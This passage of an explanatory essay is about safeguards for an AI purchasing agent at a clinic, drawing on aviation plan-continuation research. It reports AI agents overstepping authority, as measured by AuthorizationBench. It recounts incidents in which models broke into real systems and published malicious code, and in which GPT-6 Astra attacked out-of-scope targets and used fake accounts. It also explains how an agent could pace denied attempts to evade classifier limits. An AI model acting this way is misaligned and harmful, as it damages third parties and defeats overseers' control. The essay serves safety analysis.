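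Pilots also thought the criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis partly agreed. Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, going around on all 40,000 unstable approaches would produce 4,000 such outcomes instead of 120. Blajev and Curtis proposed that crews have the wheels and flaps set by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500, but that a go-around become mandatory only at 300 feet. Curtis (2017) also recommended changing "shall" to "should" in the international standard on stable approaches.

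There are good reasons to be cautious about relaxing the rule. Crews that ignored a limit at 500 feet may also ignore one at 300. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that pilots who called the criteria unrealistic may have been partly rationalizing their own decisions. The foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. The project's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the foundation adopted the new heights, so the proposal isn't evidence that pilots would follow a looser rule.

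About half of the landing excursions in that study followed stable approaches that went wrong later. A check at 500 feet can't catch these, just as the clinic's 10 a.m. check can't catch a recall at noon. Airline policies usually also require a go-around if the aircraft becomes unstable below that height, but most of the routine spoken checks come earlier.

Blajev and Curtis therefore want the monitoring pilot to report the aircraft's state at each height, even when everything is normal. If no report comes, the other pilot knows something is wrong. The clinic's recall program could send a "search completed, no recalls" message every morning for the same reason.

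They would also let crews agree on some exceptions in advance. An airline that requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might allow ten seconds on a long, dry one, if the whole crew agrees before descending. The clinic's manager could likewise decide now that a recall of lots the clinic never received won't stop orders, provided someone checks the lot numbers. This is safer than deciding when gloves are running out.

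### Stopping after repeated denials

Claude Code and Codex count how often a classifier refuses an agent's actions and intervene when the count reaches a limit. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a user, Claude Code ends the process instead, according to Anthropic.

In the version OpenAI documents, Codex stops after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. It counts these within a single turn, the work it does in response to one message. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, Claude Code also resets its consecutive count after an allowed action but keeps the total number of denials for the session.

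These counts detect an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks. The agent may be following a planted instruction or pushing too hard to finish its task, or the classifier may be wrongly blocking legitimate work, and the count can't distinguish these causes. A single denial usually isn't serious, since Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex went on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

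Stopping early also limits how many chances an agent gets to find wording that gets past the classifier. At auto mode's March miss rate of 17%, an agent that attempted a forbidden action ten times would get at least one attempt through 84% of the time, if the classifier's errors were independent. Stopping after three straight denials reduces this to 43%. The classifier would probably treat similar attempts alike, though, so the real benefit could be smaller.

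An agent can also stay under the limits by spreading out its attempts. If Codex's reviewer denies one request in every six, there are never more than nine denials in any 50 reviews, so the agent can continue indefinitely. Claude Code's session total would catch this pattern after twenty denials. But the total also includes false rejections. If 0.4% of legitimate actions are falsely rejected, an agent doing only legitimate work would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 classified actions.

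Neither count includes harmful actions that the classifier allows or never examines. If the clinic used only this tripwire, plan D would proceed without any denials, because neither the agent nor the classifier would have information about the recall.

Claude Code's safe state also depends on the user, who reviews the next action after the fallback. According to Claude Almanac, approving that action resumes auto mode. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command.

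### The price of sensitivity

Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent after three rejections. Anthropic decided against stopping it after the first because even a 0.4% false rejection rate would seriously disrupt long tasks if every false rejection ended the session.

Suppose a tripwire has a probability $f$ of a false alarm at each step, and a plan has $n$ steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that the tripwire stops a perfectly sound plan is

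$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will stop a sound 200-step plan with probability $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$.

| False alarm rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

To stop no more than 5% of sound 200-step plans, a tripwire could raise a false alarm only about once in 3,900 steps. Adding tripwires quickly raises the combined false-alarm rate. Ten independent tripwires with a rate of 0.05% per step each have a combined rate of about 0.5%, which would stop 63% of sound 200-step plans.

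Errors often aren't independent. If a program misreads one vendor's product codes, it may raise a false alarm at every step of the plans that use that vendor and none in other plans. The average rate per step could still be 0.5%, but in the extreme case only 0.5% of plans would stop. An organisation should therefore measure how many whole plans its tripwires stop, rather than infer it from the rate per step.

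If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, requiring three alarms in a row would stop only about one sound 200-step plan in 40,000. But the agent may take two more harmful steps before the third alarm. That may be acceptable for edits to a draft, which someone can undo, but the agent should stop ordering gloves after a single recall notice.

### Departures that nobody listed

A tripwire has to name something to observe, so the manager can write one only for a problem they have thought of. The recall tripwire won't trigger if a listed vendor is sold to an unreliable company, or if a nurse develops an allergy to a chemical in the usual nitrile gloves. The manager can add tripwires for both, but other surprises will remain, and each added tripwire makes false alarms more likely.

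A catch-all clause, such as "stop if anything else makes the order unsuitable", can cover conditions that the template doesn't list, but only if the executor recognises them. An agency's search for extraordinary circumstances can work in a similar way if it isn't limited to a fixed list. Ordinary software can't monitor a catch-all clause because it doesn't specify an observable or a threshold. A person or a model has to judge what is unsuitable, which brings back much of the review that the template was meant to avoid.

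The clause is still worth including because it settles what the agent should do when it does recognise a problem that no tripwire lists. An agent that reads about the nurse's allergy would have to stop, even though no tripwire mentions allergies. If the clause allows the agent only to pause and ask, an unnecessary stop leads to a $60 review and some delay.

The manager can make the clause easier to apply by tying it to the reasons for the approval. The agent would then stop if it had cause to doubt that the vendor is reliable, that the product is safe, that the clinic needs it, or that a mistake would put little money at risk. Applying these conditions still takes judgment, but they are more specific than "unsuitable", and an auditor could check the agent's conclusion on each one. They don't cover any reason the manager never wrote down.

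Some tripwires can catch unforeseen causes by monitoring their effects. For example, the clinic could suspend an approval whenever a price rises by more than 30%. This would catch a price rise caused by a shortage, a fraud or a catalogue error, even if the manager had foreseen none of them. But like a spending cap, it wouldn't detect plan D.

An expiry date is the best protection against changes that neither the agent nor the tripwires detect. If the template expires every 90 days and an unforeseen change comes at a random time, an average of 45 days will pass before the manager reviews it for renewal. A 30-day limit would reduce the average to 15 days but triple the number of renewals. The manager has to reconsider each ground for the approval at renewal, because signing out of habit would extend it unchecked.

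## Plan continuation: why people carry on when conditions have changed

A tripwire that relies on a person works only if that person notices the change and stops. Aviation researchers have studied for decades why trained pilots sometimes do neither. Plan continuation means carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to warrant a different one. It is an error if the information available at the time favoured a new plan, whether or not anything went wrong.

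### When carrying on is a mistake

Imagine the pilot of a light aircraft who sees cloud building ahead. Turning back would cost $400 for a hotel and another day's hire. Let $p$ be the probability that continuing ends in a crash, $L$ the loss from a crash, and $C$ the cost of changing the plan, including any danger in the new one. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the pilot should turn back if

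$$pL > C$$

If $L$ is $10 million, the pilot should turn back once $p$ exceeds 1 in 25,000. Continuing when $p$ is 1 in 100,000 is sensible, but continuing after worsening weather has raised $p$ to 1 in 1,000 is a plan continuation error.

Sunk-cost reasoning is one possible cause. A pilot who thinks "I've already flown 300 miles" is counting fuel already burned, which isn't part of the comparison because turning back won't recover it. Another possible cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which would make the pilot's estimate of $p$ too low. Without either, a pilot may still carry on because they are too busy flying to make the comparison.

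### Two landings

On June 1, 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, with a thunderstorm nearby. The crew had seen lightning and found the storm on their radar, but couldn't yet tell whether they would land before it arrived. Controllers then reported, in a series of messages, shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew changed runways and later switched to a different type of approach, but kept trying to land. The aircraft ran off the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

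Nine months later, controllers brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 in to Burbank, California, too high and too fast. At 1,000 feet it was still more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. It touched down at 182 knots, crashed through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously hurt.

Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes analysed both accidents in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation. They reject complacency as an explanation because it only labels what happened, and they think almost any experienced crew with the same information could have made similar decisions.

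The crew of Flight 1420 carried on partly because the signs of trouble came gradually. Together, the messages they received show that the storm had reached the airport, but the crew heard them one by one while flying the aircraft, and for several minutes their radar pointed away from the storm. People who expect a storm to be some distance off are also less likely to notice signs that it has arrived.

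Continuing then makes it harder to reconsider, because trying to rescue a bad approach takes attention away from whether it can succeed. The captain of Flight 1455 was trying to slow an aircraft that was dropping 2,624 feet a minute, and he said later that he had no idea it was going so fast.

Changing the plan also has a definite downside, while the accident it might prevent is unlikely. Abandoning a landing always uses time and fuel, and people often accept a small chance of disaster to avoid a certain but minor loss. If continuing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash each time, a pilot who does it 100 times has a 90% chance of never crashing. After so many safe landings, the pilot may well decide that the official limits are too cautious.

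Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, add that pilots feel pressure from schedules, fuel costs and other pilots. They may also need to justify a costly change of plan, which is difficult when the evidence is ambiguous. These explanations are hypotheses drawn from accident reports.

### What accidents can show

Those reports came from the US National Transportation Safety Board's study of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board cited the crew. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. According to *Plan Continuation Bias*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, almost 75% of these errors involved decisions to continue.

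In *The Limits of Expertise* (2006), Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos examined 19 American airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the National Transportation Safety Board had attributed mainly to crew error. In at least nine, they saw signs of a bias towards continuing the original plan. To avoid judging the crews by the outcome, they asked why any crew "knowing only what they knew" might have been vulnerable to error.

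That question makes the analysis fairer, but every case in the sample still ended in an accident. A crew that abandons a landing can't crash on that landing, so nearly all landing accidents involve crews that continued, as do nearly all good landings. Accident reports alone therefore can't show how often continuing is a mistake or how much it adds to the risk.

Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that one aircraft may land safely in windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, while the next gets into trouble after its crew makes the same decision. They leave open whether anyone could identify the errors described in their reports without knowing about the accidents.

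*General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) gives two examples from Australia. One pilot flew on in poor weather, turned back too late and ended up in cloud, but controllers guided the aircraft out and it landed safely. Another turned back when a front moved faster than forecast, then sensibly chose to land in a field. The aircraft hit a ditch hidden by long grass and overturned, and the pilot broke an arm. Anyone who judged the pilots by the damage would prefer the first pilot's decision to fly on, which was the wrong one.

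Batt and O'Hare sorted 491 reported incidents and accidents by what the pilot did, so that a lucky escape wouldn't count as a good decision. In 280, a pilot flying by sight had entered conditions that required instruments. In 60, the pilot made a precautionary landing, and in 151 avoided the weather in some other way. The likelihood of flying into bad weather rose during the flight and peaked in the last 20% of the distance. The data leave out uneventful flights that nobody reported.

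### Thunderstorms near Dallas

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, avoided that gap by studying ordinary arrivals. They combined weather and aircraft radar records from 63 stormy hours around Dallas-Fort Worth in 1997. Of about 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 met storms, some more than once. Software identified the aircraft that flew through a storm, and an analyst watched animated flight tracks to find those that went around one.

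A common rule of thumb is that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. The table covers encounters with weather that heavy:

| Situation | Flew through the storm |
| --- | --- |
| More than 25 km from the airport | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| No aircraft on the same route in the previous 10 minutes | 79 of 298 (27%) |
| Another aircraft on the same route in the previous 10 minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
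| More than 25 km away and on time or early | 31 of 175 (18%) |
| More than 25 km away and over 15 minutes late | 14 of 36 (39%) |

The strength of a storm was a good predictor of whether pilots would avoid it when they were far from the airport. Near the airport, so few pilots avoided storms that no measure of the weather predicted which ones would.

These results fit the idea that people are less willing to abandon a plan when they have nearly finished it, but there are other explanations. Close to an airport, pilots have less room to turn, echoes from the ground make their radar harder to read, and a detour adds much more time. Rhoda and Pawlak didn't interview the pilots, so they couldn't tell which of these reasons mattered.

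The study tested one explanation based on workload. Crews have more to do when they have to make several turns before landing than when they fly straight in. Near the airport, 67 of 79 turning aircraft (85%) flew through heavy weather, compared with 14 of 16 (88%) that flew straight in. This doesn't support the workload explanation, but with only 16 straight-in aircraft, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

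The behaviour of other crews seems to matter more. Within 25 km, over 90% of crews following another aircraft flew through heavy weather, compared with 43% of those with no aircraft recently ahead of them. Following can be reasonable, because pilots share a radio frequency and would probably hear a complaint about a rough ride. It is less reasonable if the storm is strengthening, or if the crew in front was also relying on an earlier aircraft's safe passage.

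Since the sample includes safe flights, hindsight about crashes can't explain the pattern. But the study doesn't show which pilots were wrong to continue, because that would require knowing how dangerous each storm was and what the crew could see.

### Does having come a long way matter?

In a simulator, researchers can control the weather and measure what pilots do before anyone knows how the flight will end. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, used one to test sunk-cost reasoning. Pilots flew cross-country by sight and met deteriorating weather either early or late in the flight. If past investment made pilots continue, those who met the bad weather late should have flown further into it.

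Instead, pilots who met the weather early flew longer into it before diverting, and they also judged conditions more optimistically. More experienced pilots turned away sooner. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that pilots continued at least partly because they misread the weather, and not because they took more risks as their investment grew. An earlier simulator study, *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000), also supports this explanation, because misjudged visibility and overconfidence helped predict who would continue.

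A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, one along a coast in worsening weather and one over mountains as cloud formed below. They broke the rules for flying by sight in 42% of the flights. On the coastal flight, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue. Those who continued tended to be better qualified and more tolerant of risk, so skill didn't reliably stop pilots from continuing.

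The two experiments may not conflict as much as they seem to. One measured how far pilots flew into bad weather before diverting, and the other measured whether they continued. The weather also differed, and the 2024 result appeared in only one scenario. Together, they don't support a general claim that sunk costs lead pilots to continue.

Distance flown is also an awkward measure of past investment, because on a given route a pilot who has flown further has less left to fly. Batt and O'Hare found that their three groups differed clearly in the proportion of the flight completed but not much in miles flown. This suggests that nearness to the destination matters more than miles already flown. An experiment could test this by having pilots meet the same weather 50 miles from their destination, some after flying 50 miles and others after flying 300.

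Simulator studies deal with the hindsight objection better than accident reports do, but pilots may take risks in a simulator that they would avoid in the air, because a simulated crash can't kill anyone. They also have no passengers to disappoint, so the studies may understate the effect of social pressure.

### What helps people stop

Pilots often hear that they should choose their limits before a flight, when they have time to think. AVweb's *Why Smart Pilots Crash* recommends firm minimums for this reason. Berman and Dismukes want airlines to publish and enforce landing limits as rules, because pilots may feel free to bend a limit that is only strongly suggested. Both sources offer advice rather than trial results. Pilots seldom go around after unstable approaches, which suggests that setting a limit is not enough by itself.

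A second person can stop a plan only if they speak up. On Flight 1455, the first officer saw that the approach exceeded the limits but said nothing, because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The first officer of Flight 1420 thought about telling the captain to abandon the landing, but if he said so, he spoke too quietly for anyone to hear.

Pilots in Blajev and Curtis's survey remembered prompts more often when they had gone around, but that doesn't prove prompts cause crews to go around. Crews may prompt more often when an approach is plainly going wrong, and a pilot who went around may be more likely to remember the prompt. A better test would randomly assign some simulator crews a rule that either pilot can end the approach with one word and the other must comply.

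The best experimental evidence here is for training. *The Effects of Weather Recognition Training on General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment* (Kim, 2011) reports a controlled test of teaching pilots to recognise weather cues. Trained pilots estimated conditions more accurately and made better decisions, measured by how far they flew into bad weather, although their assessment of the risk didn't change. This fits the view that many pilots continue because they misread the situation. This training won't help much when a pilot sees the danger and accepts it.

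Berman and Dismukes also suggest that crews say aloud what threatens their plan and how they would recognise it. Before crews get busy, they should ask what would show that their assumptions were wrong, and whether they would find out in time. The second question is the most useful, because a warning can't help after the last safe chance to turn back. Berman and Dismukes base this advice on accidents and report no test of it.

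Safety measures can also change how people behave. Orasanu and Martin mention anecdotal evidence that pilots take advantage of new systems by pushing closer to the limits. A pilot with a good backup plan might therefore continue longer, which is safe only if the backup is still available when the pilot needs it.

The clinic could try the same method before switching to a substitute glove. The manager and the head nurse would write down that the switch ends if a nurse reports a reaction or the usual gloves come back into stock. They would also check the vendor's cancellation deadline, and either could cancel the order before then without the other's agreement.

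## Whether an AI executor can tell that its situation has left the template

Pilots who fly on into bad weather often do so because they have misread it, and an AI executor can misread its situation too. While the clinic's agent carries out an approved plan, it may be the only one able to see that something has changed, because it reads the vendors' pages and emails. A tripwire covers only the changes that the manager listed, so the clinic depends on the agent, or on something that monitors the agent, to detect any other change that means the plan no longer fits.

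### Four steps, each of which can fail

To stop for the right reason, an executor has to:

1. know what the template takes for granted, such as that the usual gloves are safe;
2. notice a departure from it, such as a recall notice on a vendor's page;
3. judge that the departure matters for this plan; and
4. stop, or ask someone, before doing any harm.

The clinic's template never mentions safety, so the agent may not know that the manager was relying on the gloves being safe. It may never open the page with the recall notice. It may read the notice and decide that the recall covers other lots. Or it may conclude that the gloves are probably unsafe and order them anyway, because the clinic is about to run out.

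The executor has to get all four steps right, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that it knows the relevant assumption 90% of the time, then notices a departure 80% of the time, judges it correctly 50% of the time, and acts on that judgment 90% of the time. It will stop for only about 32% of departures. Perfect noticing would raise this to about 41%, while improving its judgment to 80% would raise it to about 52%. A better detector may therefore help less than its designer expects.

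An accident in San Francisco shows how an executor can notice a departure and still misjudge it. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The standard response to a side impact was to pull over, so the taxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. Cruise later recalled the software to change how its cars respond after a crash.

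The taxi registered the collision but put it in the wrong class, then correctly followed the plan for that class. A template's safe state can fail in the same way, because the executor has to recognise what kind of trouble it is in before it can choose the right way to stop.

### What novelty detection can settle

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is software that flags inputs unlike its training data. It addresses only the noticing step. A detector trained on the clinic's past orders would flag the first order of latex gloves, but it would also flag purple nitrile ones, which are harmless. If its only input were order forms, it would miss plan D, as the formal tests did. The detector isn't given the manager's reasons for approving the class, so it can't determine whether an unusual order matters. And flagging an order doesn't stop it unless somebody has connected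 the flag to the payment system.

It is hard to guarantee that an AI executor will notice when its situation has left the template. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines when a program can learn to detect cases from classes that were missing from its training data, and proves several theorems showing that in certain settings it can't. The program learns only from familiar cases. If nothing limits what novel cases look like, some may be indistinguishable from familiar ones, and any rule that accepts the familiar ones will accept those too. A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about the novel cases, for instance that they look clearly different from the familiar ones.

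Detectors may still be useful despite these theorems, because some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, as Fang and colleagues point out. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a fixed amount of training data to be enough for every problem of a given kind, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the problem. A designer may still be unable to tell in advance how much data is enough, since that can depend on facts the designer doesn't have.

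More order forms would not help the clinic's detector with plan D. Access to the recall register would help, but only if unsafe gloves appear in the register. This assumption about novel cases would fail for a defect that nobody had reported yet.

### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user asked for. In one example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional messages. Emily has lost nothing important, but she had asked only for advice.

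AuthorizationBench, a benchmark published in October 2026, has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the results that count as completing it, and particular actions that would exceed it. The agent can always complete the task without taking those actions, but no access control prevents it from taking them.

Every task also puts some pressure on the agent, and several of these pressures resemble a template going out of date. An earlier instruction may still seem to apply even though the agent could find out that circumstances have changed. Documentation may describe how a system used to work. A large amount of material may bury an early detail that defines the limits of the task, which tests whether the agent still remembers the assumptions when it needs them.

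Zhang and colleagues ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They used two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Share in which the agent exceeded its authority |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best and worst combinations of model, effort and harness | 10.5% and 26.6% |
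| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| Overstepping that would and wouldn't cause direct harm, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% and 20.8% |

Completing the task was no sign of good behaviour, since agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed.

The most useful comparison for a template is between ordinary and malicious pressure. The models resisted malicious pressure better, probably because developers train them to distrust commands planted by strangers, whereas an outdated note or an urgent item next to the task doesn't look like an attack. For the clinic, a forged approval might therefore be less dangerous than an honest email from last year in which the head nurse wrote that latex was fine. But the size of the gap depends on how persuasive the planted instructions were,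 and better attacks might close it.

The rates for low and high effort are nearly equal overall, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. More reasoning can help an agent see a limit or find a reason to pass it. The clinic would have to test its own model at both settings.

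The agents also did not become reliably more careful when overstepping would do harm. The difference in the matched pairs was small enough to be due to chance.

Repeating a task also often changed the result. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times with each combination. The agent completed the task within its authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but it did so all three times in only 63.6% of the sets. A clinic that tests its agent once on each kind of order, and sees it complete them within its authority, will be somewhat too confident in it.

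The tasks came from known failures, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work. It may be too low even for these tasks, because the judges looked only for the actions listed in advance. The runs lasted about five minutes at most, so they don't cover a purchasing agent that works from the same template for three months. The score also can't be used to tell which of the four steps failed, since an agent that never saw the limit would get the same score as one that saw it and carried on.

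### Does asking the user help?

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of exceeding their authority were 40% lower when agents consulted the user.

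This is an association, and asking may not be the cause. The adjustment does not account for how obvious the limit was in each task. An obvious limit could make an agent more likely both to ask and to stay within the limit, even if the answer it received made no difference.

In 313 runs the agent both overstepped and asked something at some point, but in 214 of them (68.4%) every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. In the other 2,034 runs with a question, the agent later overstepped in only 99, or 4.9%. This low rate doesn't show that asking early prevents overstepping, because an agent that oversteps in its first action can never be in the group that asked first. A proper test would make a random half of the agents ask at a fixed point and compare the two halves.

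Unlike most real users, the simulated user always replied, and it was instructed to refuse every unauthorized action the agent proposed. Real users approve nearly everything, so asking them might prevent far fewer unauthorized actions in a busy clinic. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking. They also didn't measure how many of the questions were needless, and a manager who had to answer a needless question about every third order would have little reason to keep the template.

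### Told that the internet wasn't there

The most serious cases occurred during tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information.

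The models' instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where they could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In template terms, the models started with a false assumption from a source they had good reason to trust, then encountered evidence against it.

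| Model | Evidence that the target was real | How the model interpreted it | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real company's website | It recognised that the system was real, and in two runs reasoned that it must be part of the exercise | Carried on, took login details and reached a database of live records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Publishing software required a working email account, and the security certificates were genuine | It didn't recognise the certificates, and took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems |
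| An internal research model | The machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | It concluded that the target was real | Stopped, after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one company's application |

Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It needed an email address to publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number before it found a free email provider. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. When outside computers began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

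In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic based that account largely on the models' written reasoning. In a later, longer assessment, it concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. It now finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task.

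The later assessment also discloses a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth, but it illustrates why an agent needs a way to stop. If the clinic's ordering software accepts only a completed order, an agent that has correctly recognised a recall has nowhere to report it.

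### Changing the evidence partway through

Anthropic's assessment includes experiments that change an agent's situation mid-task. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, edited the evidence it saw, and observed whether it acted differently. Responses varied among the three models.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real. Its main error was to assume that anything it could reach was within the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack largely corrected this, and the model went ahead much less often.

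Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better detector would have helped little, because the model could mention the danger and still proceed.

The research model continued the attack in most of the restarted runs, so its decision to stop in one run was partly luck. That run was weak evidence that newer models recognise such situations, and Anthropic had warned in July against concluding much from it.

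The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command without what had come before. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system, so the model was able to recognize the evidence but didn't do so while working on the task. This resembles self-attribution bias, in which models judge their own work too kindly in the conversation that produced it. But the copies also didn't see the false statement that there was no internet, which could explain some of the difference.

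Such behaviour may not require a false statement, though. In 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to its report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Most of the reported cases involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

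In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on a real network. These results are also Anthropic's assessment of its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

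### GPT-6 Astra and the automated reply

AISI built a test around such incidents and applied it to OpenAI's models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the test. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. The researchers gave each model a difficult security exercise, a list of the networks in scope, and usually a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so nobody was harmed. The researchers switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block attacks.

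GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Astra also created fake identities and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The original instructions listed what was in scope and left the AI to infer the rest. When Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. They used the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, so the rate of 26 in 50 is much higher than usual. The drop is still encouraging for anyone who writes templates, and the clinic's manager could add a similar line about products the clinic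 has never bought.

The 4 remaining attacks need another explanation. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about scope, and it sometimes classified a target as out of scope and attacked it anyway. Its reasons included that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of those ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. The reply was always an automated message telling it to proceed using its "best judgement". The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating that the message was probably automated. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the simulated user would have refused. Asking can protect a user only if someone considers the question, and an automatic reply can make things worse because the agent may treat it as consent. If the clinic's manager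 is away, the agent should receive a refusal by default rather than an out-of-office message.

OpenAI's own results are much more favourable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's safety overview also concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be right, because Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to elicit this one behaviour, and an agent can respect limits in most tests yet break them when every permitted approach has failed. A single rate of overstepping therefore means little without a description of the test.

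Souly and colleagues' main reservation is that GPT-6 Astra may have carried out some of the attacks because it recognised signs of a simulation, but they still find the behaviour concerning. The Anthropic incidents give a reason to agree with them, since a model that attacks whenever it believes a target is simulated will also attack real targets that it mistakes for simulated ones.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the same concern about unauthorized attacks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, with what the company described as stricter safeguards against high-risk security requests.

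AISI had tested a version of that model before its release. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this version and GPT-6 Astra both took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. The test measured whether the models could break in, not whether they would stay within their authority, so it isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse at recognising limits. It does mean that a failure to recognise them could do more damage. A configuration error in the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so even a careful organisation had again given agents an environment that didn't match its description.

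### Relying on the executor or on an outside monitor

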